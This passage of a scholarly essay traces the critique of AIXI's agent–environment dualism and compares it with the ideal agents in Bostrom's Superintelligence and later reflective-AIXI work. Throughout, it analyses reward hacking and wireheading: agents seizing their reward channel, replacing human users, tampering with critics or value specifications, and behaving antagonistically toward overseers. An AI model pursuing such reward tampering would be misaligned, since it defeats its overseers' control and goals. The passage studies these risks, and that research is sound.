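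Three months after the comment, Legg (2008) described AIXI in his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, as a theoretical model of a superintelligent agent. In the abstract, he says the problem with the theory is that it assumes infinite computing resources, which was the usual caveat at the time. He reports that AIXI was "not widely known in academic circles", though it had captured the imagination of people interested in AGI, and that even they were somewhat confused about it. Few people were working on the theory, so few could have noticed a flaw in its treatment of agents.

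### The first formal papers

In 2011, three papers developed the criticism in much more detail. Dewey's *Learning What to Value* explained why a very capable reward maximiser would take control of whatever produces its rewards, and distinguished an agent's mathematical definition from the machine that implements it. Ring and Orseau's two papers gave formal models of agents that could alter their inputs or lose their original programs.

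*Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard 2014) illustrates Dewey's point with an agent whose rewards come from human users. The agent would try to replace the users with a mechanism that gives rewards more reliably. Like the delusion box, this is mainly a problem with AIXI's aim rather than its dualism.

Dewey's paper was circulating by 25 April 2011, when Welch (2011) responded to it in an internet newsgroup. Welch agreed that reward maximisers would start hacking their own rewards if they became too intelligent. But he criticised Dewey for ignoring existing work on reinforcement learning, and argued that any machine built to the paper's alternative designs would also be a reward maximiser. He did not discuss the machine's hardware.

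The formal work came from people close to Hutter. IDSIA, an AI institute near Lugano in Switzerland, published his 2003 report. Legg did essentially all his thesis research there and thanked Orseau among the colleagues who had helped him. Ring gave an IDSIA email address on the paper about space-time embedded intelligence. Schmidhuber, who was on Legg's thesis committee, helped edit the 2011 conference proceedings that contained Dewey's paper and one by Ring and Orseau. By then, researchers working on AIXI had good opportunities to learn that its agent model left something out.

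Also in 2011, Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent AI safety researcher, published *AIXI and Existential Despair* on LessWrong. He credits others on the site with observing that a physical approximation of AIXI can't reason about its place in the universe. It might take itself apart for spare parts or fail to recognise itself in a mirror. He considers these failures mild compared with what is likely to happen if the machine works well enough to learn physics.

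Christiano imagines the machine inside an indestructible box, so an anvil can't hurt it. As it learns more about the physical world, it comes to doubt that its decisions have any effect and begins to behave erratically. This can happen because physical laws that explain the whole room also explain the signals leaving the box. A hypothesis based on such laws doesn't need the machine's actions as a separate input. Under such a hypothesis, all the machine's actions have the same expected value, so even a tiny weight on a strange hypothesis can decide what it does.

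Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that AIXI lacked a proper account of its place in the world, but they disagreed about what it would do as a result. Yudkowsky expected AIXI to be too confident that it would go on making choices, whereas Christiano expected a successful approximation of it to lose confidence that its choices mattered. Both predictions follow from the boundary between agent and world, but a single machine probably wouldn't fail in both ways at once.

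Not everyone who noticed the gap thought it was important. Jan, a member of the AGI mailing list, took notes on Tim Tyler's video about AIXI. The first problem in the notes is that AIXI has no representation of itself and is not embedded in its environment, but the comment after it is "that's not a serious flaw". Around 2011, a LessWrong commenter warned that AIXI might accidentally eat its own brain, but thought it might not be hard to teach it that it had one.

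### A footnote and a correction in 2012

The limitation also appeared in a philosophical book on superintelligence. In a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) say that they are not discussing the reinforcement learning agents of their day. They write that such an agent might hack its own reward function, and that it may be unable to become superintelligent because it "does not model itself and therefore can't protect or improve its own hardware".

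This states the problem clearly, but only in passing. Muehlhauser and Helm cite both Dewey, and Ring and Orseau, for the danger of reward hacking, but they cite no source for the sentence about hardware. Ring and Orseau's result on mortal agents makes that sentence look too strong, because in their special case the reward-seeking agent cares only about protecting its program. So the problem comes from what AIXI leaves out of its model, not from reward as such.

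Another footnote in the same chapter concerns Legg's formal definition of intelligence. Muehlhauser and Helm object that the definition uses a "dualistic" model of agent and environment, which does not represent the agent's computation as a physical process that uses physical resources. Anyone who followed the reference would have found the Cartesian problem, although neither footnote mentions AIXI by name.

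Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox did name it in another chapter of the same book. They pointed out that AIXI's definition assumes the best action will always be chosen, even after the machine that makes the choice is predictably destroyed. They credited this point to a personal communication from Dewey on 22 August 2011. Fox also described the problem in a LessWrong wiki entry that explains why a self-improving machine needs a model of itself.

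A reader made a related correction around 2012 while discussing a paper by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed in Oxford. Armstrong was defending the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and had written that AIXI was theoretically the best agent for maximising a utility function.

The reader replied that this was false. AIXI maximises a reward signal, and a designer who wanted it to care about the state of the world would have to rewrite much of it. The reader then listed the conditions under which AIXI is optimal:

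- The goal is a function of what the agent senses.
- The agent is "Cartesian", with a boundary between it and its environment.
- It has unlimited computing power and access to a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever finish.
- The environment is computable.
- The agent's initial beliefs match the Solomonoff prior.

Armstrong thanked the reader, said he would see what needed reworking, and remarked that Dewey had reviewed the paper without raising the problem. Dewey had already told Yampolskiy and Fox about the problem, and the exchange with Armstrong mainly concerned reward, so he hadn't necessarily missed it. His silence suggests that people who knew about AIXI's limits didn't always mention them when someone called it the best possible agent.

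### The last eighteen months

From 2013 to March 2014, Bensinger developed the anvil remark into a full argument in a series of LessWrong posts. He wrote *Solomonoff Cartesianism* before *The Problem with AIXI* to show readers that the problem starts in a method of prediction and then affects the choice of actions. Soares applied the criticism to self-modification in 2014.

Three AIXI specialists commented anonymously on Bensinger's series. One accepted that AIXI cannot fully understand its own workings, but thought that people can't either.

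Another reader objected to giving Yudkowsky all the credit for the problem, because researchers in reinforcement learning already knew about traps and often ruled them out by assuming an ergodic environment. The objection is fair, and Hutter's example of heaven and hell shows that he knew about traps too. The critics' new contribution was to ask what happens when an event changes the process that makes the choices.

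Muehlhauser and Hibbard's article would have been the easiest introduction for an outsider. It explains the models from 2011 and 2012 in a few pages without equations. It also says that new work is "dissolving the agent-environment boundary" and that competitors may spy on or hack an agent whose computations take place in the environment. But the article is dated only 2014, so we can't be certain that readers had it before July.

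The table grades the main items by what they contributed to the recognition of AIXI's dualism.

| Date | Item | Grade | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2003 | Hutter on mortal robots | Passing remark | Readers of a technical report, and of a book from 2007 |
| 2003 | Yudkowsky's challenge to AIXItl | Worked argument, partly unpublished | Members of the AGI list and users of its public archive |
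| March 2008 | The anvil comment | Passing remark | Blog readers |
| 2011 | Dewey | Worked argument | Readers of conference proceedings, and newsgroup users by April |
| 2011 | Ring and Orseau | Formal model | Readers of conference proceedings |
| 2011 | Christiano | Worked argument | LessWrong readers |
| 2012 | Muehlhauser and Helm | Passing remark | Readers of an academic book and of MIRI's papers |
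| 2012 | Yampolskiy and Fox | Passing remark | Readers of the same book |
| About 2012 | Correction to Armstrong's paper | Passing remark | LessWrong readers, including Armstrong |
| December 2012 | Orseau and Ring | Formal model | People at the Oxford conference and readers of its proceedings |
| 2013 to March 2014 | Bensinger | Worked argument | LessWrong readers, including three AIXI specialists |
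| 2014 | Soares | Worked argument | LessWrong readers |

### How close the criticism came to Bostrom

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute had several connections to the critics. In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson online about how suddenly AI might overtake people. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) describes Hanson as a research associate of the institute. Bostrom also wrote with Yudkowsky, and Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter cites a forthcoming work by the two.

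Yudkowsky was also known at AI events in Oxford. In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) recorded, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn recalled what Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer, had told AI developers at the Winter Intelligence Conference there. Looks had said that they should listen to Yudkowsky even if it was annoying to admit he was right. Tallinn was discussing how to make AI friendly to people, so the remark is weak evidence of how many in the audience had heard of the anvil.

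Armstrong's case is the most direct evidence from inside the institute. He had read and accepted a correction stating that AIXI's optimality was limited to Cartesian agents. A colleague of Bostrom's therefore knew about the restriction around two years before the book came out, although there is no evidence that he discussed it with Bostrom.

In December 2012, the institute hosted the fifth AGI conference in Oxford, along with a second meeting on the impacts of AGI. The conference proceedings contain both of Orseau and Ring's formal papers from that year, *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* and *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, one directly after the other. Anyone at the conference could have learned about them.

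*Superintelligence* reports a poll of people who attended the two meetings, in which 72 of 111 (65%) replied. So Bostrom drew some of his evidence from the gathering where the most complete formal treatment of the problem appeared. But the poll asked for opinions about the future of AI, and doesn't show which talks he attended or which papers he read.

Bostrom had certainly read Dewey's 2011 paper, because his book uses the paper's formal account of agents that learn what to value. So he had seen a discussion of AIXI-like agents that separates the mathematical agent from its physical implementation. There is no comparable evidence that he had read the 2003 exchange, the anvil comment or the footnotes by Muehlhauser and Helm. Bensinger's and Soares's posts appeared too late to have much influence on the book, even if he saw them.

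## What ideal agent does Superintelligence describe, and does it share the boundary?

Bostrom (2014) defines the ideal agent of *Superintelligence* in a box headed "An optimal Bayesian agent" (pp. 10–11). The box is part of a short history of AI research. Just before it, Bostrom explains that many learning methods approximate the same ideal, an agent that makes the best possible use of its information.

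The agent in Box 1 learns much as AIXI does, but its hypotheses are complete worlds, which can include the machine the agent runs on. Its hypotheses therefore contain no Cartesian boundary, although its calculations still happen outside every world it considers. This is an interpretation of a very brief text. Bostrom does not compare his agent with AIXI in the box, and he does not present complete worlds as a solution to dualism.

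### The agent in Box 1

Bostrom uses "possible world" to mean one maximally specific way that everything could turn out. The agent starts with a probability for each world, higher for simpler ones. The programmers can add any background knowledge they want the agent to have.

Bostrom suggests measuring a world's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a complete description of it. This length is the world's Kolmogorov complexity. Endnote 30 gives the mathematics and cites Hutter's 2005 book. If the string $x$ describes a world, its Solomonoff probability is

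$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\,=\,x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ and $\ell(p)$ mean the same as in the AIXI formula, and the sum covers every program whose output begins with $x$. Unlike AIXI's programs, these take no input, and each one generates a whole world, including whatever the agent does in it.

The formula needs a small change before it fits the box. $M(x)$ counts every output that begins with $x$, so the probability of a short history includes the probability of all the longer histories that continue it. Complete worlds are supposed to be mutually exclusive, so their descriptions would need an end marker or a fixed length. Bostrom warns in endnote 29 that he leaves out technical details of this sort.

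To explain learning, Bostrom compares probability to sand spread evenly over a sheet of paper. Each area is a possible world, and simpler worlds have larger areas. When an observation rules out some worlds, the agent removes the sand from those areas and spreads it evenly over the rest. AIXI updates its probabilities over programs in the same way.

To choose actions, the agent needs a utility function $u$, which gives each possible world a number for how desirable it is. The expected utility of an action $a$ is

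$$EU(a) = \sum_w u(w)\,P(w \mid a)$$

where $P(w \mid a)$ is the probability that the agent would give to world $w$ if it learned that it had just taken action $a$. At each step, the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility and picks at random if there is a tie.

Bostrom calls the learning rule and the decision rule together an "optimality notion". He says researchers in AI, philosophy, economics and statistics have widely used essentially the same one. Nobody could build the agent, and the only reason he gives in Box 1 is the amount of computation it would need. He asks the reader to imagine worlds containing only a computer monitor with 1,000 × 1,000 pixels, each of which is always on or always off. There are 2^1,000,000 such worlds, which is more than all the computations anyone expects to take place in the observable universe. An agent could not even list these worlds,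 let alone all the other possible ones.

He still thinks the ideal is useful, both as a standard for judging practical methods and because people can sometimes work out what an optimal agent would do. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online guide from September 2014, similarly summarises the box as describing an agent that is impossible to make but useful for measuring imperfect agents. Its summary does not discuss where the agent is in the world.

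### Does Bostrom mention AIXI?

The name AIXI does not appear in Box 1, in the more formal account of ideal agents in chapter 12's Box 10, or in the endnotes to either box. The index has no entry for AIXI or Hutter.

But Bostrom drew on the theory behind AIXI and knew the people who worked on it. He cites Hutter's 2005 book for the Solomonoff probability and again as background to Box 10, and his bibliography includes a 2001 paper in which Hutter set out his universal theory. On page ix he thanks Hutter, Legg, Schmidhuber, Yudkowsky, Christiano, Fallenstein and Armstrong, among others, for extensive discussions. Dewey and Muehlhauser gave him especially detailed comments.

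Bostrom also cites the chapter by Muehlhauser and Helm whose footnotes criticise the dualistic model, though he refers readers to a different part, on the complexity of human values. None of this shows what he discussed with whom. But the absence of AIXI's name doesn't show that he didn't know about it, or that nobody around him knew its limits.

### What the agent expects from an anvil

Suppose Box 1's agent runs on a robot, and its utility function gives 10 to any world where the robot survives and 1 to any world where it breaks. The agent's worlds fall into four groups.

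| Worlds in which | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| The robot drops the anvil on itself and breaks | 0.18 | 1 |
| The robot drops the anvil on itself and survives | 0.02 | 10 |
| The robot leaves the anvil alone and breaks anyway | 0.008 | 1 |
| The robot leaves the anvil alone and survives | 0.792 | 10 |

The worlds in which the anvil falls have a total probability of 0.2, and those in which the machine also breaks have a total probability of 0.18, so the probability of destruction after dropping the anvil is 0.18/0.2, or 0.9. If the robot leaves the anvil alone, the probability of destruction is 0.008/0.8, or 0.01.

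$$EU(\text{drop}) = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1.9$$

$$EU(\text{leave}) = 0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 10 = 9.91$$

The agent leaves the anvil alone. It needs no special symbol for death, because its utility function assigns a number to a world with a crushed robot in it, as it does to any other world.

Bensinger's argument about program length is weaker against complete worlds. A program that generates a whole laboratory would need extra bits to make the robot's circuits survive the blow. It also does not need the rule that AIXI's programs use to connect percepts and actions to a simulated world.

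The agent also avoids the reversal that Martin, Everitt and Hutter found in AIXI, which can come to prefer death if its designers lower every reward. Subtracting 11 from every utility in the table makes survival worth −1 and destruction −10. Dropping the anvil is then worth −9.1 and leaving it alone −1.09. The gap is still 8.01, because in Box 1 each world has a utility whether or not the agent survives in it.

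For the same reason, nothing in Box 1 makes the agent value its own survival, even though it can represent its own destruction. If the designers assigned a value of 20 to worlds in which the robot wrecked itself to save a child, and those worlds were likely enough, it would wreck itself.

### The two agents compared

| | AIXI | Box 1's agent |
|---|---|---|
| What a hypothesis covers | The percepts that follow the agent's actions | Everything that ever happens |
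| The agent's own actions | Inputs, with no probability | Events in the world, with a probability |
| Which hypotheses get more weight | Those with shorter programs | Those with simpler descriptions |
| How it learns | Discards programs that would have produced other percepts | Discards worlds that conflict with its information |
| What it values | The total reward in its percepts | The whole world |
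| Its later choices | The same maximising rule makes all of them | Whatever the machine does in each world |
| Its own calculations | Unlimited, and outside the environment | Unlimited, and outside every world |

The second row resembles Hutter's idea of treating AIXI's actions as random variables. Box 1's agent has to do something like this, because it cannot calculate $P(w \mid a)$ unless it gives action $a$ some probability beforehand.

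AIXI and Box 1's agent treat their later choices differently, and this affects how much information is worth to them. In the earlier example with two levers and two pulls remaining, the left lever always gives a reward of 4 and the right gives 10 with probability 1/3. AIXI pulls right because it assumes that it will make good use of what it learns. Box 1's agent, however, might predict from its possible worlds that the machine will choose its last lever by a coin toss.

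| Next pull | Average from this pull | Average from the last pull | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 3.67 | 7.67 |
| Right | 3.33 | 3.67 | 7 |

It pulls left, since there is no point in paying for information that the machine won't use. If it predicts that the machine will choose well, it gets the same result as AIXI. It therefore needs an accurate forecast of its own behaviour, which AIXI has by assumption.

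This makes Box 1's agent much better suited to self-modification. If it were in the stamp-collecting robot's place, it would look at the worlds in which it presses the button, find only one stamp in each, and not press it. It therefore meets both conditions that Everitt and colleagues later gave for harmless self-modification.

AIXI has an advantage over the agent in Box 1. Its designers don't have to define the goal in terms of the world, because the goal arrives through the reward channel as a number. A utility function over worlds has to identify what is valuable in a complete description of a world. Even the rule "10 if the machine survives" requires a test for which patterns in a very long string count as the machine. Bostrom makes this point about human values on page 186, where he says that a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness must define happiness in terms that ultimately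 come down to mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers. He calls the task of getting a goal into the machine the value-loading problem.

### What Box 1 leaves outside the world

To calculate $P(w \mid a)$, the agent has to know in which worlds it takes action $a$, so it has to find itself in each world's description. If a world contains two identical robots, and one lifts its arm while the other keeps still, Box 1 gives no rule for deciding which of them is the agent. The same problem arises with observations. If one robot sees a red light and the other a blue one, an agent that sees red can't rule out this world, although it has learned something about where in the world it is. This problem doesn't arise for AIXI, because its programs predict only what arrives at its own input. Philosophers call facts about one's place in the world indexical, and Bostrom mentions on page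 292 that a set of possible worlds might leave them out.

An agent that is certain what it will do has another problem. Endnote 31 gives Bayes' rule for updating on evidence $E$, which divides by the probability of $E$. In the anvil example, the agent gave dropping the anvil a probability of 0.2. If it had been certain that it would leave the anvil alone, it would have had to divide zero by zero to work out what dropping it would do. So Box 1's agent can compare only actions it has not completely ruled out, even if it had good reasons for ruling out the others.

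Calculation also uses none of the agent's resources. A world can contain a hot processor, and the agent can work out what the heat will do. In the furnace example, it would foresee the damage and choose the yard. But the calculation that leads to this choice isn't one of the options it compares. In Soares's HeatingUp game, the agent might understand that Omega will measure its temperature, but by then its long comparison of actions would have made it hot. It could win by installing a simple program before the game started, if that was on its list of actions.

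Under this rule, the agent is also better at foreseeing damage to its memory than at detecting it afterwards. In some of the worlds it considers, heat alters its memory tomorrow. But if heat altered its memory yesterday, the agent starts today from the altered probabilities, and Box 1 has no step for checking them. Orseau and Ring studied this problem in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*.

The deepest difficulty is that no world in the prior contains the agent. Every world is the output of a program, and no program can carry out Box 1's calculation exactly. A world may contain a robot that has made the same choices as the agent so far, but a different process must be producing them. AIXI's hypotheses also leave out AIXI, and making the hypotheses larger doesn't solve the problem.

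A practical AI that only approximated the ideal would be computable, and a possible world could include it. Its difficulty would be size, because it would have to use its own computer to reason about a world that contained that computer and everything else.

### The reinforcement learner in chapter 12

At the end of Box 1, Bostrom says he will discuss other notions of optimality in chapter 12, and he does so in Box 10, on pages 194 to 196. He says he relies on Dewey's paper, with further ideas from Hutter, Legg, Yudkowsky and others. Box 10 begins with the same loop of actions and percepts as AIXI, over a fixed number of cycles.

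The optimal reinforcement learner, which Bostrom calls AI-RL, chooses its action in cycle $k$ by the following rule, written here in AIXI's notation.

$$\text{action}_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k,\,a_{k+1}e_{k+1}\dots a_m e_m} (r_k + \dots + r_m)\; P(a_1e_1 \dots a_me_m \mid a_1e_1 \dots a_{k-1}e_{k-1}a_k)$$

The sum runs over the present percept and every possible sequence of later actions and percepts. The agent multiplies the reward in each sequence by the probability of that sequence, given the history so far and the action it is considering.

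This brings back most of AIXI's interface. The agent again receives its reward as part of a percept, and its hypotheses are again about histories of actions and percepts. Each history has exactly $m$ cycles, so a robot that breaks in cycle 5 of 10 still gets five more percepts in the formula. At best, the agent can predict that they will be blank and carry no reward.

But AI-RL has only one "max", where AIXI has one for every remaining cycle, so its own later actions are part of what it predicts. If it is certain that it will follow the best policy from then on, and it predicts percepts as AIXI does, it makes the same choices as AIXI. If it expects heat to scramble its program, it can assign probability to the random actions that would follow. Bostrom leaves $P$ unspecified in Box 10 and does not comment on this difference. A reader who knew Hutter's work would recognise the set-up in chapter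 12 immediately, but the chapter does not simply restore AIXI.

### From rewards to values

Bostrom does not recommend the reinforcement learner. He argues on pages 188 and 189 that its final goal is always to maximise reward, whatever it learns, so a capable enough agent is likely to take control of its reward signal, which he calls wireheading. While the agent is weak, people can keep it away from its reward channel and reward only the behaviour they want. A strong agent has a strong incentive to end this arrangement, so Bostrom describes our relationship with it as "fundamentally antagonistic".

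In an endnote on pages 290 and 291, Bostrom limits his argument to agents whose final goal is reward, which he says describes most methods in use. He notes that researchers often define reinforcement learning as a type of problem, and that an agent with a quite different goal might be good at solving such problems.

Bostrom's next agent, the observation-utility maximiser, replaces the total reward with a utility function over the history of actions and percepts. The designers could give low utility to any history that showed signs of self-deception, such as one in which the agent had reprogrammed its camera. Bostrom thinks this could avoid wireheading in principle, but that such a utility function looks forbiddingly difficult to write.

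The interface makes the task harder. Suppose somebody else tampered with the camera before the agent's first cycle, and the fake images match real ones exactly. The worlds with and without the tampering then produce the same history, so a utility function over histories must assign them the same value, while a utility function over worlds can assign them different values. Bostrom switches to utility over worlds at this point in Box 10, though he says only that it may be "more natural" to define utility that way.

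The last agent, AI-VL, doesn't know its utility function and has to learn it. Its rule is

$$\text{action} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{w} P(w \mid E, a) \sum_{u} u(w)\, P(V(u) \mid w)$$

Here $E$ is all the agent's evidence, and $V(u)$ is the statement that $u$ is the right utility function by a criterion the designers chose. For each possible world, the agent considers which utility functions would meet the criterion there and how good the world would be according to each.

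Bostrom's illustration is a letter in a sealed envelope. The agent's goal is to realise whatever values the letter describes, but it hasn't read the letter. For example, the letter could be equally likely to ask for a clinic or a library, and opening the envelope could lower the agent's utility by 1 unit.

| Action | If the letter asks for a clinic | If it asks for a library | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
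| Build a clinic | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Build a library | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Read the letter, then build | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Reading the letter first is best if the agent predicts that it will then build the right thing. Bostrom expects such an agent to put a high value on finding out what its goal is, and to avoid drastic actions that might be irreversible mistakes.

A new form of tampering is possible if the criterion refers to whatever the letter says at the end, because the agent could replace the letter with a demand that is always satisfied. Bostrom's example is the demand that for every integer there should be a larger one. This would be worth 10 with certainty, which is more than 9. The designers therefore have to refer to the letter as it was at a particular time. They also have to define time, because an agent that understood time as the movement of a certain clock's hands might move the hands.

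AI-VL is closer to Box 1 than to AIXI, because its hypotheses are possible worlds and its formula no longer contains cycles. But in Dewey's original version, given in endnote 16, the value learner still works with histories of actions and percepts, and Bostrom describes his switch to possible worlds as a simplification of the notation. This is the best evidence against reading too much into the switch. It does remove part of the Cartesian boundary, but he seems to have made it mainly because possible worlds are easier to work with.

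### The endnotes on physical agents

Bostrom comes closest to stating the problem with AIXI in endnote 15 to chapter 12, on page 291, where he adopts Dewey's distinction between an abstract agent and its physical implementation. He writes that it is often useful to imagine an agent's program interacting with a formally specified environment, but that this is an idealization. A real agent's controller "is itself part of physical reality", and the outside world can interfere with it directly, not only by sending it percepts, so at some point one has to consider the physical structure that carries out the program.

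The note belongs to a passage about a type of AI with two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that scores them. The actor tries to keep the critic's disapproval low. Bostrom points out that a clever enough actor could do this by altering or eliminating the critic, because the critic is just a physical process in some computer. He used this to show that separating a goal from a reward signal does not protect the goal. He did not ask what an agent would do if it was unaware that it was physical, which was Bensinger's question. Neither the note nor Box 10 changes the formulas to account for the physical machine.

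Endnote 19, on pages 292 and 293, goes through AI-VL's formula and lists what remains unclear, including what counts as an action. Sending an electrical pulse to a motor obviously does, but an agent can also act internally, for example by writing to its working memory. Bostrom says the agent would ideally consider these internal actions too, since they can have important consequences. AIXItl lacked this kind of action in Soares's Precommitment game.

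But Bostrom sees that including all of them leads to a regress. To evaluate one action, the agent has to perform many computations. If each computation is also an action that it must first evaluate, it needs further computations for each of those, and it never gets started. With ten computations per evaluation, the third level already requires 1,000. He suggests using a rule of thumb to select a limited number of actions for explicit evaluation. The system could later evaluate changes to that rule and so come closer to the ideal over time.

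This would work for a practical machine, but it gives up the claim that the agent always takes the best action. The rule of thumb that makes the first selection is outside the calculation, much as AIXI's planner is, at least until the rule selects itself for review. The same note raises two more doubts. The set of possible worlds may be too narrow, as it would have been if nineteenth-century physicists had drawn it up and left out curved space. The agent also needs some way to be uncertain about logic and mathematics, which ordinary Bayesian agents lack because they are supposed to know every logical consequence of their beliefs at once.

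### Decision theory and the prior in chapter 13

Read literally, Box 1's rule follows evidential decision theory, in which an agent judges an action by what the action would be evidence for. Causal decision theory considers only what the action would cause. The difference matters in the prisoner's dilemma that Yudkowsky's readers used against AIXI. If the agent thinks there is a 0.9 probability that its twin will make the same move, then under Box 1's rule cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, so the agent cooperates.

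The same rule can make an agent avoid bad news. For example, a machine that can test itself and repair any fault it finds may avoid the test if, in most of its possible worlds, machines of its kind run it only when something has already gone wrong.

| Choice | Probability of a fault | Worth if sound | Worth if faulty | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the test | 0.5 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Skip the test | 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 9.2 |

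The agent skips the test, even though testing doesn't cause faults and can only help if there is one. It would avoid this mistake if its other evidence already settled how likely a fault was.

Bostrom treats the choice of decision theory as open on page 223 and does not commit himself to the evidential theory. At the start of the notes to chapter 12, he says that he is keeping things simple. His candidates include the causal and evidential theories and the newer timeless and updateless decision theories. He says the choice could matter when there are several copies of the same agent program, and that a mistake could amount to an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's future.

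He also considers letting the AI work out the right decision theory for itself. It would need an interim theory to do so, and under that theory it might permanently rewrite itself to use a bad one. As a precaution, he suggests a deliberately simple interim theory that leaves out exotic considerations and is replaced by a better one under set conditions. He therefore treats self-modification as a hazard that comes from a flawed decision rule, whereas the hazard in Soares's games is that AIXI's rule does not cover its own replacement.

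Chapter 13 returns briefly to the prior from Box 1. Bostrom points out on page 225 that this prior gives zero probability to an uncomputable universe, and that people don't understand well what would follow if the universe is in fact uncomputable. In the same passage he worries about an AI that rules out mind–body dualism from the start, but he means the theory about minds, not the modelling assumption that critics of AIXI call dualism.

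Bostrom hopes that enough evidence would remove moderate differences between priors. Evidence can't help when a prior assigns a world zero probability, since no observation can raise it. Box 1's agent assigns zero probability to any world that contains an exact copy of the agent, though Bostrom does not draw this connection when he discusses the prior.

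## Have later versions of AIXI put the agent inside its world?

Neither AIXI nor the agent in Bostrom's Box 1 gives any probability to a world that contains an exact copy of itself. Researchers removed this limitation from AIXI in 2015 and 2016 with a device called a reflective oracle. Later versions also make the agent predict its own actions. Each version removes part of the Cartesian boundary, but all of them still give the agent unlimited computing power, and only some let it foresee damage to the program that chooses its actions.

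### Reflective oracles

Two programs that try to predict each other by simulation never finish, because the first has to run the second, which has to run the first, and so on. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues compare this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups holds poison by guessing what his opponent expects him to guess.

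A reflective oracle avoids the regress because it answers questions about a program without running it. In the simplest version, every program outputs 0 or 1, and each question consists of a program and a threshold *p*. The oracle must answer yes if the program's probability of outputting 1 is above *p* and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random. The programs in these questions may consult the same oracle.

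The oracle needs random answers to handle programs that contradict it. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would make that probability 0, and always answering no would make it 1, so either fixed answer would be wrong.

If the oracle says yes with probability *r*, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *r*. When *r* is below 1/2, the program outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle should always say yes, which would make *r* equal to 1. When *r* is above 1/2, the oracle should always say no, which would make *r* equal to 0. Only *r* = 1/2 is consistent, because the program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, the one case in which the oracle may answer at random. If the program asked about a threshold of 0.7 instead, the oracle would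 say yes 30% of the time and the program would output 1 with probability 0.7.

The same thing happens when two agents try to outguess each other, as in the game of matching pennies. Each player shows heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and otherwise the second wins. Suppose each player asks the oracle whether the other is more likely to show heads, and then picks the winning reply. If the first player leaned towards heads, the second would always show tails, so the first would always show tails too, which contradicts the lean towards heads. The only consistent result is that both players show heads half the time.

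A program can also use the oracle to estimate a probability. It first checks whether the probability is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries narrow the probability to an interval of width 1/1024.

Several of AIXI's critics helped develop this repair. Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 and proved that they exist. That year, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used them to build a version of AIXI.

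### Reflective AIXI

In reflective AIXI, each hypothesis is a program that can consult the oracle. Such a program can carry out the agent's calculation, so the agent is no longer harder to compute than its hypotheses. The agent can therefore assign some probability to a world that contains another reflective AIXI.

In game theory, a player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give some probability to the strategies the other players actually use. This is hard to arrange when every player chooses the best reply to their beliefs. Suppose player 2's list of possible opponent strategies leaves out player 1's. Adding it changes player 2's beliefs, which may change player 2's best strategy. That new strategy may be missing from player 1's list, and adding it may change player 1's strategy again. The lists have to be rich enough from the start to contain the best strategies of players who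 use them.

Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein constructed such a class in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). The class includes agents that choose the best action according to their beliefs over the class itself. The original grain of truth problem dates from 1993 and concerns repeated games with known rules. Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, later wrote that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to it, and they supplied the missing proof.

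A grain of truth makes an agent's predictions converge to the truth, but it doesn't ensure good choices. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* gives an example in which such an agent may keep playing badly in an unfamiliar world, because it can stay wrong about the results of actions it never tries. The paper gives a better guarantee for agents that use Thompson sampling. These agents pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and act for a while as if it were true. They approach a Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain by changing strategy alone.

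Reflective AIXI is also easier to approximate than the original. A limit-computable reflective oracle exists, and Wyeth and Hutter point out that this gives reflective AIXI an algorithm that can be stopped at any time for its latest guess. No one has shown that the original AIXI has such an algorithm.

The oracle lets reflective AIXI consider worlds that contain things that reason as it does. If it sees an anvil flatten an identical robot, it can suppose that the robot was running the same calculation. Bensinger said AIXI could not do this. But reflective AIXI still treats its own actions as free inputs, and its formula still assumes that an intact planner will make every later choice.

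The repair also removes one way to represent the agent's death. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. In AIXI, the missing 0.1 can stand for death. Reflective AIXI's oracle has to assign that 0.1 to 0 or 1, so it treats the program's probability of outputting 1 as some number between 0.6 and 0.7, and no probability is left to stand for death. Reflective AIXI can still consider programs that send a blank image and no reward forever, but their weight depends on their length, as in Bensinger's argument.

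Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)" approach to embedding the agent. They consider its unlimited computing power a serious drawback because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat repeated self-improvement.

### Self-AIXI

AIXI assumes that it will choose well in future. In 2023 Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, described an agent that has to learn this from its own record. Self-AIXI has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. At each step, it chooses its action by the rule

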